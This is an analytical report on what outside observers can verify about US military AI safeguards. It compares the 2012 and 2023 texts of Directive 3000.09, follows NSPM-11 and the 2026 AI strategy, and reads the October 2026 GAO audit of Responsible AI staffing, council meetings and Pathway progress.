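# What outside observers can verify about US military AI safeguard practice

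## What a safeguard is and three ways to measure it

The US Department of Defense uses artificial intelligence to sift drone and satellite imagery, forecast repairs, suggest targets and, increasingly, steer unmanned aircraft and weapons. Department officials counted 378 separate uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Since 2012 the department has also built up safeguards. A safeguard is any rule, review, test or office meant to keep a military AI system lawful, reliable and under human responsibility. One example is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. Another is Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which is based on ethical principles from 2020 and a 2022 plan known as the Pathway.

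Observers disagree about whether these safeguards weakened after the administration changed in January 2025. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of civilian harm. Someone who thinks little has changed can point to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which in March 2026 still listed Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, as US policy. Both can be right, because the same safeguard can remain in written policy, lack staff, and be impossible for outsiders to observe in use. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same word while measuring different things.

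The department also has two names. Executive Order 14347, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), lets officials use "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. Statutory references to the Department of Defense remain controlling until a law changes them. In July 2026 the House passed a bill that would make the new name statutory, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In late October the change was still not law, and the Pentagon's chief spokesman was urging Congress to keep it in the final bill, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. Anyone searching for a rule or a contract therefore has to try both names, and the new name on a memorandum's letterhead is not evidence that the policy has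 changed.

### The bodies involved

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI across the department and oversees Responsible AI. The officer's office, also called the CDAO, is therefore responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and keeping AI trustworthy. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work before troops receive them.

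GAO audits the executive branch for Congress. The inspector general does similar work from inside the department and reports to the department's head and to Congress. The House and Senate armed services committees draft the annual defense authorization bill, which sets policy for the department and often orders it to produce reports. The House committee finished its latest version in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). A Senate report accompanying an earlier bill prompted GAO's audit of Responsible AI.

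Some of these bodies are safeguards, while others only monitor them. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known to federal managers as the Green Book, excludes the work of outside auditors and inspectors general from an agency's own controls, which remain management's responsibility. CDAO and DOT&E, by contrast, are both safeguards and sources of evidence. If DOT&E tests fewer systems, a safeguard weakens and the public record shrinks, which makes the weakening harder to see.

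### Rule in force, capacity and practice

Suppose the department has a rule that no AI tool for picking targets may reach a unit until a board of eight specialists has tested it and signed a certificate. Over a year, all eight leave and nobody replaces them.

One way to measure this safeguard is to check whether its written rule is still in force and what it now requires. By that measure nothing has changed, and an officer who hands out an uncertified tool still breaks the rule. Another way is to measure capacity, meaning the staff, money, tools and meetings available to carry out the rule. That capacity has fallen from eight people to none.

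Practice is what people do with a particular system or operation, regardless of what the text requires or who is on the payroll. Here, the same text and the same empty board are consistent with four different practices. The tools may be piling up uncertified, in which case the rule now works as a ban and arguably protects people better than before. A deputy may be signing certificates without testing anything. Units may be getting the tools without certificates. Or the Army may have lent its own testers, who do the work as well as the eight did.

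Federal auditors draw a similar distinction in the Green Book, which has managers assess a control (roughly, a policy or procedure that keeps a risk down) in three steps. For design, they ask whether the control could address the risk if it worked as intended. For implementation, they ask whether the control exists and whether the agency has put it into operation. For operating effectiveness, they ask whether people applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently, and who applied it. A control that is badly designed or never put into operation cannot operate effectively, but a sound design doesn't ensure that a control is put into operation or operates effectively.

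A shorter GAO text, *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, contains a case similar to the empty board. An agency has a policy on estimating costs but cannot properly analyze the risks in its estimates because it lacks trained staff. GAO classifies this as a deficiency in operating effectiveness. Here it would count as a failure of capacity. We measure staffing separately from operation because an auditor inside an agency can check the files to see what the staff did, while an outsider can usually learn how many people an office employs long before learning whether they reviewed a given drone. The outsider's first measure is also narrower than GAO's "design", because a rule can be valid and unchanged but too weak for its purpose from the day it was signed.

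### The case for each measure

Written rules are binding. Superiors can order people to comply with them, inspectors can check conduct against them, and Congress can attach duties to them, as it did when it required the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. Written rules are also the easiest evidence to compare, because anyone can read two dated versions side by side. But a department can comply fully with a rule and still do very little. Many rules permit exceptions, and officials who waive a review under a waiver clause are still complying with the rule.

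The argument for measuring capacity is that it predicts whether people will follow the text. The Green Book says, "People are what make internal control work." The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) applies this to the military, noting that Responsible AI and the related policies on autonomy may require dedicated staff for testing, monitoring and governance throughout a system's life. Capacity predicts failure more reliably than success. An office with no staff will almost certainly not review anything, but a commander in a hurry may ignore careful work from a fully staffed one. The Green Book lists management's overriding of controls among the reasons why no system of controls gives absolute assurance.

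A safeguard protects people only if it is carried out in practice. Toh and Ayoub give the example of operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently but may become too willing to defer to the machine. A civilian can still die because nobody caught a misidentification, even though the rule exists and the operator is at the post. Practice is therefore the best measure, but it is also the one outsiders can least often get. Toh and Ayoub find that basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, how safe they are and whether their use complies with the laws of war is often hidden from both Congress and the public. This makes it tempting to draw conclusions about practice from what can be learned about texts and staffing.

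A central office's capacity may be a poor stand-in for practice across the department. CDAO officials described their arrangement to GAO as "federated". Under the Pathway, CDAO supplies guidance and policy, while the military services and defense agencies (which the department calls components) carry out the work and find their own people for it. That design might need only a small headquarters, so low staffing there would not necessarily indicate weak practice in the components. The audit lends this some support. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, reports that nine of the ten components GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had taken steps to do so.

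I think the objection succeeds against the crude use of headcounts and fails against a more careful one.

Some work can only be done by a center, such as passing one service's lessons to another. The department's Responsible AI council, the forum for that exchange, stopped meeting for some months. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration," as Bot Mutiny quotes the audit. The department's own estimate of what the center needed was ten Responsible AI posts, which it authorized in 2023, a year after the Pathway had handed execution to the components. It had filled three of them by February 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* reported (Oliverio, 2026). Guidance that establishes oversight bodies in the nine components is evidence about rules, but it doesn't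 show whether anyone staffs those bodies. A central headcount is therefore a fair measure of central functions, but a claim about the whole department's capacity also needs figures from the services.

### Levels, changes and causes

Only a change in a safeguard can be erosion, so a report that "the board has fewer reviewers than it had" could be evidence of erosion, while "the board has too few reviewers" only describes a level. Toh and Ayoub keep the two apart when they write that the Biden administration's rules on AI risk were inadequate to begin with, which is a judgment about a level, and may be weakened further, which is a warning about a possible change. Merging these into "the rules have become inadequate" makes a claim different from either.

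Showing that a safeguard has eroded requires a baseline (its earlier state), a date for that baseline, and the same measure at both ends. The last requirement is the easiest to break without noticing. For example, Toh and Ayoub cite a report that the military's unclassified spending covered more than 800 AI projects as of 2023, and GAO's figure for February 2026 is 378 use cases. Projects and use cases are different units, so these figures cannot show a trend in either direction, though comparing them would suggest that the department halved its use of AI while rushing to adopt it. Workload also matters, because eight reviewers have less capacity for each tool when they face a hundred tools a year than when they face ten.

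The answer can also depend on the dates chosen. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Comparing mid-2024 with spring 2025 would show that the council had stopped meeting, while comparing the end of January 2025 with September 2025 would show that it had resumed. Both comparisons are accurate, so anyone who makes only one should explain why they chose those dates.

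Claiming that a safeguard hasn't changed requires observing it at two different times, just as claiming that it got worse does. A lack of news about the safeguard doesn't count as an observation.

Even if the change is real, its timing alone does not establish its cause. The council's lapse began before the administration changed, and the officials attributed it to other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Other weaknesses are older. The inspector general's office, DoD OIG, reported in November 2024 that CDAO was overdue with both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. A December 2023 GAO audit recommended that CDAO set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. The department replied in August 2024 that it needed more money to do this in full, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. A weakness found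 in 2026 may therefore date from 2023, though this does not clear the current leaders, who may have made it worse through further neglect.

Reorganization is a third possible cause of the vacancies. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. GAO, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, describes the office as unlikely to fill its vacancies while it restructures after that move. This is better evidence of a cause than timing because it gives a mechanism linking the move to the vacancies, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended the effect. Blaming a policy of weakening safeguards would require more evidence, such as an order to cut the posts, a budget line that removed them, or a pattern in which safety offices shrank while comparable offices in the same reorganization did not.

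### Questions to put to a source

Five questions do most of the work when a new document or news story turns up.

1. Which measure does it bear on? A directive is evidence about the rule, a staffing table about capacity, a test report or an account of a strike about practice. Many headlines take their evidence from one and their verb from another.

2. Who supplied the information? GAO is independent of the department, but much of what it reports about CDAO's staffing and meetings came from CDAO officials. An auditor's name on the cover does not turn an official's account into something the auditor saw. A newspaper story about the audit adds no second witness.

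3. What period does it cover? The date of publication can mislead badly. GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and some of its figures were eight months old when it came out. A single date gives a level and no change.

4. How much of the department does it cover? GAO's survey took in ten components and one AI use case from each, and GAO itself warns against generalizing from it. Classified programs may be missing altogether.

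5. What would the source look like if the claim were false? Take the claim that nobody reviews a certain class of weapon any more, with the absence of any published review as the evidence. If the claim were false and the reviews were going ahead in secret, the public would see the same blank, so the blank is worth almost nothing. An official's assurance that all is well has the mirror-image problem, because officials would probably give it in either case. Admissions against interest are worth more. CDAO officials had little reason to tell auditors that their own council had stopped meeting unless it had.

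## Checking whether a rule is still in force

Outsiders can check the rule in force more directly than the other two measures, because the department posts many of its unclassified rules on a public website. The check takes five steps.

1. Find the official text. The department calls its standing rules issuances, a class that includes directives, instructions, manuals and directive-type memorandums, according to the Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances*. Its Directives Division keeps them on one website for unclassified systems and another for classified ones. News stories and law-firm summaries help a reader learn that a document exists, but they are no substitute for it.

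2. Confirm its date and status. The first page carries an effective date and a line headed "Reissues and Cancels", which names whatever the document replaces. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the instruction on how the department writes such rules, took effect on January 20, 2026 and canceled a version from August 2016. A place on the official site does not prove that a text is current. The superseded 2012 text of Directive 3000.09 is also there, at an address almost identical to that of the 2023 text.

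3. Look for later documents that cancel, amend or reinterpret the rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances* page links to a list of the newest issuances, but its database of canceled ones opens only to holders of a department access card. The menu of the Department of War page of recent issuances marks policy memorandums the same way. A memorandum can therefore change how officials apply a directive without leaving anything on the site that an outsider could read, so the search has to extend to the White House, Congress and the trade press. Even a public memorandum may exist in two versions: Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reissued a memo on approving weapons that shoot down drones.

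4. Compare the old and new wording, including the definitions, because a change in the glossary alters every clause that uses the word.

5. Read the exceptions. They may be in the scope paragraph, a list of exemptions, a waiver clause or a different document altogether.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), effective January 25, 2023. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

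An autonomous weapon needs senior review twice unless it falls under a short list of exemptions. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. If later changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets take the weapon outside what the officials approved, it must go through both reviews again.

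In the first review, which mainly covers design and plans, the officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Lawyers must also have completed a full legal review.

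The testing requirements apply more widely than the senior review. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo realistic trials and rigorous hardware and software checks, regardless of its purchasing route or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) evaluates the weapons under its oversight and approves the operational test plans for major programs. Changes made after a weapon's first operational trials require further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work.

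The directive also reproduces the department's five AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
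- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing within them throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Both senior reviews include a check that any AI in the weapon is consistent with these principles and with the Pathway.

### The human in the loop

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", usually meaning a person who selects or approves each target before the weapon fires, though many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the same correction before the 2023 revision, which did not add the phrase.

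The actual standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. The Congressional Research Service explains that it concerns broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a set area for a set time has exercised some judgment, and the reviewers decide whether that amount is appropriate. The wording is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment suits every context.

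The department itself has spread the misreading. In June 2026 one of its officials told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be true in practice, but it is wrong about the directive's text, which sets out how officials may approve weapons that select their own targets. Someone who believes the official may find no human-in-the-loop requirement in the next version and report that a safeguard was removed, even though the directive never contained one.

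Overstatement also occurs in more careful work. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) offers the "natural reading" that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The policy's text supports only the narrower claim that such a weapon needs approval at both senior reviews or a waiver. It does not show whether any weapon has received either in practice.

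### The 2012 and 2023 texts side by side

The superseded version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), makes it possible to practice the comparison before a new text arrives.

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Acts without further intervention by a "human operator" | Acts without further intervention by an "operator" |
| Approvers | Policy and acquisition under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both reviews | Policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman at both; research under secretary at the first, acquisition under secretary at the second |
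| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select humans as targets | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, or deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against materiel targets only |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No equivalent sentence |
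| AI | No mention | Specific tests, plus consistency with the Ethical Principles and the Pathway |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

The deletion of "human" in the first row changes nothing, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. A search for deleted words would still flag it. Secondary sources can also get the wording wrong. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer cites the 2023 revision but still quotes the "human operator" wording.

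In the row on lost communications, the 2012 text barred designing a semi-autonomous drone to pick its own targets after losing its radio link. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to act autonomously loses the semi-autonomous exemption, so such a drone would go to senior review. That protects people about as well as the old rule if officials review strictly, but less well if they approve readily or someone waives the review. Among the other rows, the new AI duties add protection, while the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles lets more weapons skip the review.

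All of these changes date from January 2023, so a critic who discovers them in 2026 and counts the looser ones as erosion since January 2025 is using the wrong baseline. A reissue also doesn't by itself show that the Department of Defense changed its mind. One of the reasons given in the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* was the routine requirement to reissue directives within certain periods.

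### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion matters most for current disputes, because software that recommends targets to human planners is arguably not a weapon system. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI already automated or advised on steps before anyone aims a weapon. Observers who want to know which safeguards cover those tools will have to look in other rules.

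The directive also covers weapons that don't need the senior review, and semi-autonomous weapons are the broadest such class. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security poses a harder case, in which an operator sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't specify whether a swarm that hunts them down one by one is still attacking the group the operator selected. A program office that decides it is can treat the swarm as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review.

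A weapon's classification also depends more on its intended use than on its technical ability. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the US defense company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but leave the final decision to an operator. Such a weapon can qualify as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only with an operator making that decision. Commanders need specific approval to switch it later to a use outside the exemptions.

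The waiver rule has also changed. Since 2023, any one of four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need": the Under Secretary for Policy, either of the other two under secretaries, or the Vice Chairman. Under the 2012 wording, the three approvers made the request, apparently together.

The clause lets the Deputy Secretary waive the two approvals and the list of things officials must verify before giving them, but not the testing duties or the duty to design for human judgment. Reports that the Deputy Secretary can "waive the directive" therefore overstate this power. It is less clear whether the waiver extends to legal review. The 2023 clause lacks the 2012 clause's express protection for legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services and defense agencies to have lawyers review every such weapon.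 On the plain wording, a weapon granted a waiver would still need testing and a legal review, though three senior officials would no longer have to verify that either had happened.

The directive also doesn't define urgent military need, and it sets no expiry date for a waiver and no conditions to replace the waived review. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

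### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The most important later document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It affects two older texts in different ways. Under NSPM-11, the Secretary of War "shall issue an update" to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and must review the directive every year after that, but NSPM-11 does not itself change the directive's text. NSPM-11 also "hereby rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25, which ceased to be in force when President Trump signed NSPM-11.

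Memorandum 25 was President Biden's October 2024 policy on AI in national security, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says the memorandum was rescinded because it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The rescission also covers "associated guidance" but does not list the documents. These probably include the risk-management framework that the Biden White House issued alongside the memorandum, but outsiders cannot tell whether less prominent documents are also covered.

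This rule was in force in January 2025 and no longer is, so the claim that somebody removed it is correct. Whether protection fell overall depends on what replaced it. NSPM-11 requires, in general terms, rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within the same 90 days. Anyone arguing that the rescission left a gap needs to find that policy, or establish that nobody issued it, and then compare the current requirements with those in Memorandum 25.

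Directive 3000.09, which predates Memorandum 25 and does not depend on it, remained in force. NSPM-11 requires the directive's update to fit the administration's AI policy, but that policy includes both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so the requirement does not determine how the directive will change. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warned clients of a potentially radical change. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the task of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not so concerned because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Both statements are forecasts and should not count as evidence of what the new text will contain.

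The deadline seems to have passed without a public result. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote in late July. Around the start of September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that the deadline would fall that week. News and web searches in early December 2026 found no published update.

Some secondary pages indicate otherwise. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11* (2026) describes the update as "independently confirmed as having occurred". But the same page shows 86 days left until the deadline and lists publication of the new text as something to watch for. It also acknowledges that its compilers had not retrieved the text of NSPM-11. The mix-up may come from the department's own announcement of the 2023 revision, which has moved to the war.gov address and begins by announcing the update "today" without giving a date. Readers can tell the announcement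 is old because it quotes Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy secretary under Biden.

The silence since September has two possible explanations.

If the department missed the president's deadline for replacing the 2023 text, that text still applies in full, because an order to replace a rule does not suspend it. The delay would not show that safeguards had weakened, and it would be weak evidence that officials were defending the old rule, since drafts stall for many reasons. Nobody outside government could sue to enforce the deadline, because NSPM-11 expressly creates no enforceable rights.

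Or the department may have issued a new text without publishing it. The version on the public site would then be out of date, and people quoting it wouldn't know. Withholding the text would itself be a change, since the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, but observers couldn't tell from that whether the new rule was weaker or stronger. The best signs of such a text would be the notice of changes that the department must send the defense committees, or a later contract or instruction that cited a 2026 version.

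The public evidence does not distinguish between these two cases. Outside observers can say that the 2023 text is the latest public version and that no replacement had been made public three months after the deadline, but they cannot know that the directive is unchanged.

If a new text appears, it will prove only that the department acted. Observers will have to start the comparison again, checking each clause against the 2023 version. The first clauses to check are those that define a specific target group, list the exemptions, name the approvers and set the scope of the waiver, because small edits there can change how many weapons go to a senior official for review.

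### A name that stays while the content moves

Rules can also change without being cancelled. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department (Department of War, 2026). One passage is headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It keeps the term but deals with other subjects. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memorandum orders CDAO to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days.

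In the older texts, Responsible AI meant putting the five Ethical Principles into practice. The January passage doesn't cover testing, traceability or the ability to switch a system off. The strategy doesn't mention the principles or the Pathway, so it cancels neither. GAO's October 2026 audit keeps the older meaning but also reports that the strategy "clarified" the term to require models free of limits on lawful military use. The term now has two official meanings, and a statement that "the department remains committed to Responsible AI" could refer to either.

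A usage policy is a restriction that the company selling a model places on its customers. Removing it takes away one layer of restraint but leaves the department's own rules in place, so how much this weakens safeguards depends on what one counts as a safeguard. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not vendors, should decide how armed forces use their tools. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, however, a company would have trouble objecting that a use breached Directive 3000.09, or that the department had since relaxed the directive, because it is department policy and not a statute.

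The strategy could also change other rules indirectly. Hegseth ordered CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum but set no deadline. Directive 3000.09 relies on some of that guidance. Its glossary refers readers to the Pathway instead of defining "robust AI", and both senior reviews check for consistency with the Pathway. If CDAO rewrote the Pathway, the standard that weapons must meet would change without any change to the directive's text, so comparing versions of the directive would not reveal it.

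An exception can also appear in a separate document. The strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The strategy also lists test and evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that the department should eliminate. Most of Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory, including testing duties that its own waiver clause does not cover. The strategy does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board's power extends to it. It would be wrong to report as settled either that the board can waive weapons testing or that the directive's narrow waiver clause is the only way around its requirements.

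Press coverage helped publicize the strategy but is unreliable on such details. Defense One (2026) counted Responsible AI itself among the blockers, although the strategy discusses it in a separate passage and does not call it a blocker. The same article reported that the "any lawful use" order went to the research under secretary, but the memorandum assigns it to the acquisition under secretary. Anyone relying on the article to follow up on that order would have asked the wrong office.

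### What a text can support

Observers can use a dated official text to confirm that a duty exists or has been removed or redefined, but not that anyone performs it. Directive 3000.09, for example, does not show how many weapons have gone to senior review, how long the reviews took, or whether officials ever rejected a weapon.

It can, however, show where evidence of performance should exist. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that program offices document each decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. If people are following the rule, those records exist. An auditor can ask to see them, and finding none would be much stronger evidence that people aren't following the rule than a lack of press releases.

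Classified annexes limit what observers can verify even about the rules themselves. The January strategy has one, which covers special initiatives, and NSPM-11 ordered another within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues". An annex could tighten a public rule, exempt certain programs from it, or deal with something unrelated. A protection that seems to be gone may therefore have been restored in an annex, and one that seems intact may not cover the programs that matter most. The public record doesn't show which is more likely. Writers can avoid this problem by limiting their claims to the public text. Readers can verify that "the public text requires two senior reviews", but not that "every autonomous weapon must pass two senior reviews".

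## Reading the GAO audit of Responsible AI

Auditors can ask for records that outsiders cannot see. On October 14, 2026, GAO published a 24-page question-and-answer report, GAO-27-107837, which is the fullest public account so far of how the department carries out its AI safeguards. It covers Responsible AI, not the senior review of weapons.

In 2024 senators asked GAO to review how the department was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. Starting that September, the auditors interviewed officials, collected documents and surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that deal respectively with military intelligence, maps and imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. Each component answered questions about one AI use case, a specific scenario in which it employs AI. The survey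 ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's summaries of the cases were current through March 2026.

Most of GAO's figures describe a single point in time and don't measure change, because GAO ran its survey only once and was not asked whether safeguards had weakened since January 2025.

| Finding | Date | Who supplied it |
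|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 authorized Responsible AI posts filled | February 2026 | CDAO officials |
| 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort unfinished | April 2026 | CDAO's records |
| No meetings of the Responsible AI Working Council | Late 2024 to August 2025 | CDAO officials |
| 378 AI use cases across the department | February 2026 | CDAO officials |
| 4 of 10 use cases with no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | Summer 2025 | Survey respondents |
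| 3 of 10 respondents unsure whether anyone will continuously monitor the system | Summer 2025 | Survey respondents |
| 4 of 10 offices with no operational risks identified | Summer 2025 | Survey respondents |
| 9 of 10 components with oversight bodies set up or begun in guidance | Summer 2025 survey | Components |

These figures are mostly about capacity, and they cover practice only as far as officials described it. None of them comes from a test of an AI system.

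### The Pathway and its 64 lines of effort

In May 2021, a year after the department adopted its AI Ethical Principles, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memorandum that set six priority areas, or tenets, for applying them: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the workforce, and an "ecosystem" that includes cooperation with allies. The Responsible AI Working Council then wrote the Pathway to carry out the memorandum, according to GovConWire's *Pentagon launches strategy for responsible AI implementation*.

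The result was a 47-page plan, which FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) described as listing lines of effort (tasks for particular offices), goals and estimated timelines under each tenet. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the department finished was for components to designate or hire Responsible AI leads. FCW reported that the department expected those leads to share their best practices and the ways their systems had failed. Another task produced the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online platform for assessing AI projects, which ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023) called a key deliverable of the plan.

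The tenets are less binding on officials than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction", although the department had signaled that people should implement it. A program that ignores a tenet may therefore not be breaking a rule, though ignoring it could still be unwise.

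By April 2026, CDAO's records showed 35 lines of effort finished and 29 unfinished. The 29 cannot by themselves show erosion, because a count of finished tasks hardly ever goes down, but the work may have slowed. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the department's strategic management plan for fiscal 2025 set targets of completing 56 percent of the Pathway by fiscal 2024, 76 percent by fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by fiscal 2026, or about 36, 49 and 54 lines of effort. The 35 finished by April 2026 fell short of the first two targets, and the deadline for the third had not yet arrived.

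The oldest target is the most useful for working out when the department fell behind. It called for 36 finished lines by the end of fiscal 2024, in September 2024. If 35 were finished in April 2026, then at most 35 were finished in September 2024, unless some were later reopened. So unless CDAO changed how it counts, the department was already behind its own plan before the administration changed.

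How far behind the department was in September 2024 matters a great deal for interpreting its later progress. If it had finished 35 lines by then, it finished none in the next year and a half, and most of that stall falls under the current leadership. If it had finished only 20, it completed another 15 in that period, slightly faster than before, and progress was slow throughout. A count from around January 2025 would settle the question. The department presumably has one, since it was measuring itself against annual targets.

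Finished lines are also weak evidence that a safeguard works. A component that designated a Responsible AI lead in 2022 and lost that person in 2025 still has a finished line. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The department can evidently count tools as delivered while some of the people who need them have no access.

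In the Pathway, the Department of Defense made CDAO responsible for "enabling, assessing, and tracking" the implementation of Responsible AI. CDAO did track it, but Bureaucracy Times reports that GAO found the office had developed no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. CDAO could therefore count completed tasks without knowing whether they made any system more trustworthy, and outside observers can't use that count to show that safeguards improved or got worse.

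In April 2026, CDAO could still show auditors the state of all 64 lines, three months after Hegseth's AI strategy gave Responsible AI a second meaning and omitted the Pathway. The strategy therefore probably did not end the Pathway, unless CDAO's records were just an old spreadsheet that someone retrieved for GAO.

### The council that stopped meeting

The Working Council has been the department's permanent working-level forum for Responsible AI since May 2021. Its lapse is the audit's best evidence of change, because GAO describes the council before, during and after the lapse.

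Officials elsewhere in the department described problems the gap caused. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and that Air Force officials struggled to get information about other components' practices while building their own governance structure. These accounts matter because they come from outside CDAO. They are more credible because officials from four components reported such problems and CDAO conceded the basic fact, though a component that is behind on its own work does have a reason to blame headquarters.

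The meetings had stopped before the administration changed, which contradicts the simplest version of the erosion claim, that the new administration ended them. But the lapse continued for more than six months after January 20, 2025, and the new leaders could have called a meeting in February if they had wanted a working council. The meetings later resumed under the same administration. The audit therefore supports the claim that this safeguard weakened across two administrations and then partly recovered.

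Even the date when the council began missing meetings is uncertain, because it had no charter and no document set how often it should meet. If members had been meeting monthly, they were missing meetings by the end of 2024, but if they had been meeting twice a year, they didn't miss one until the middle of 2025.

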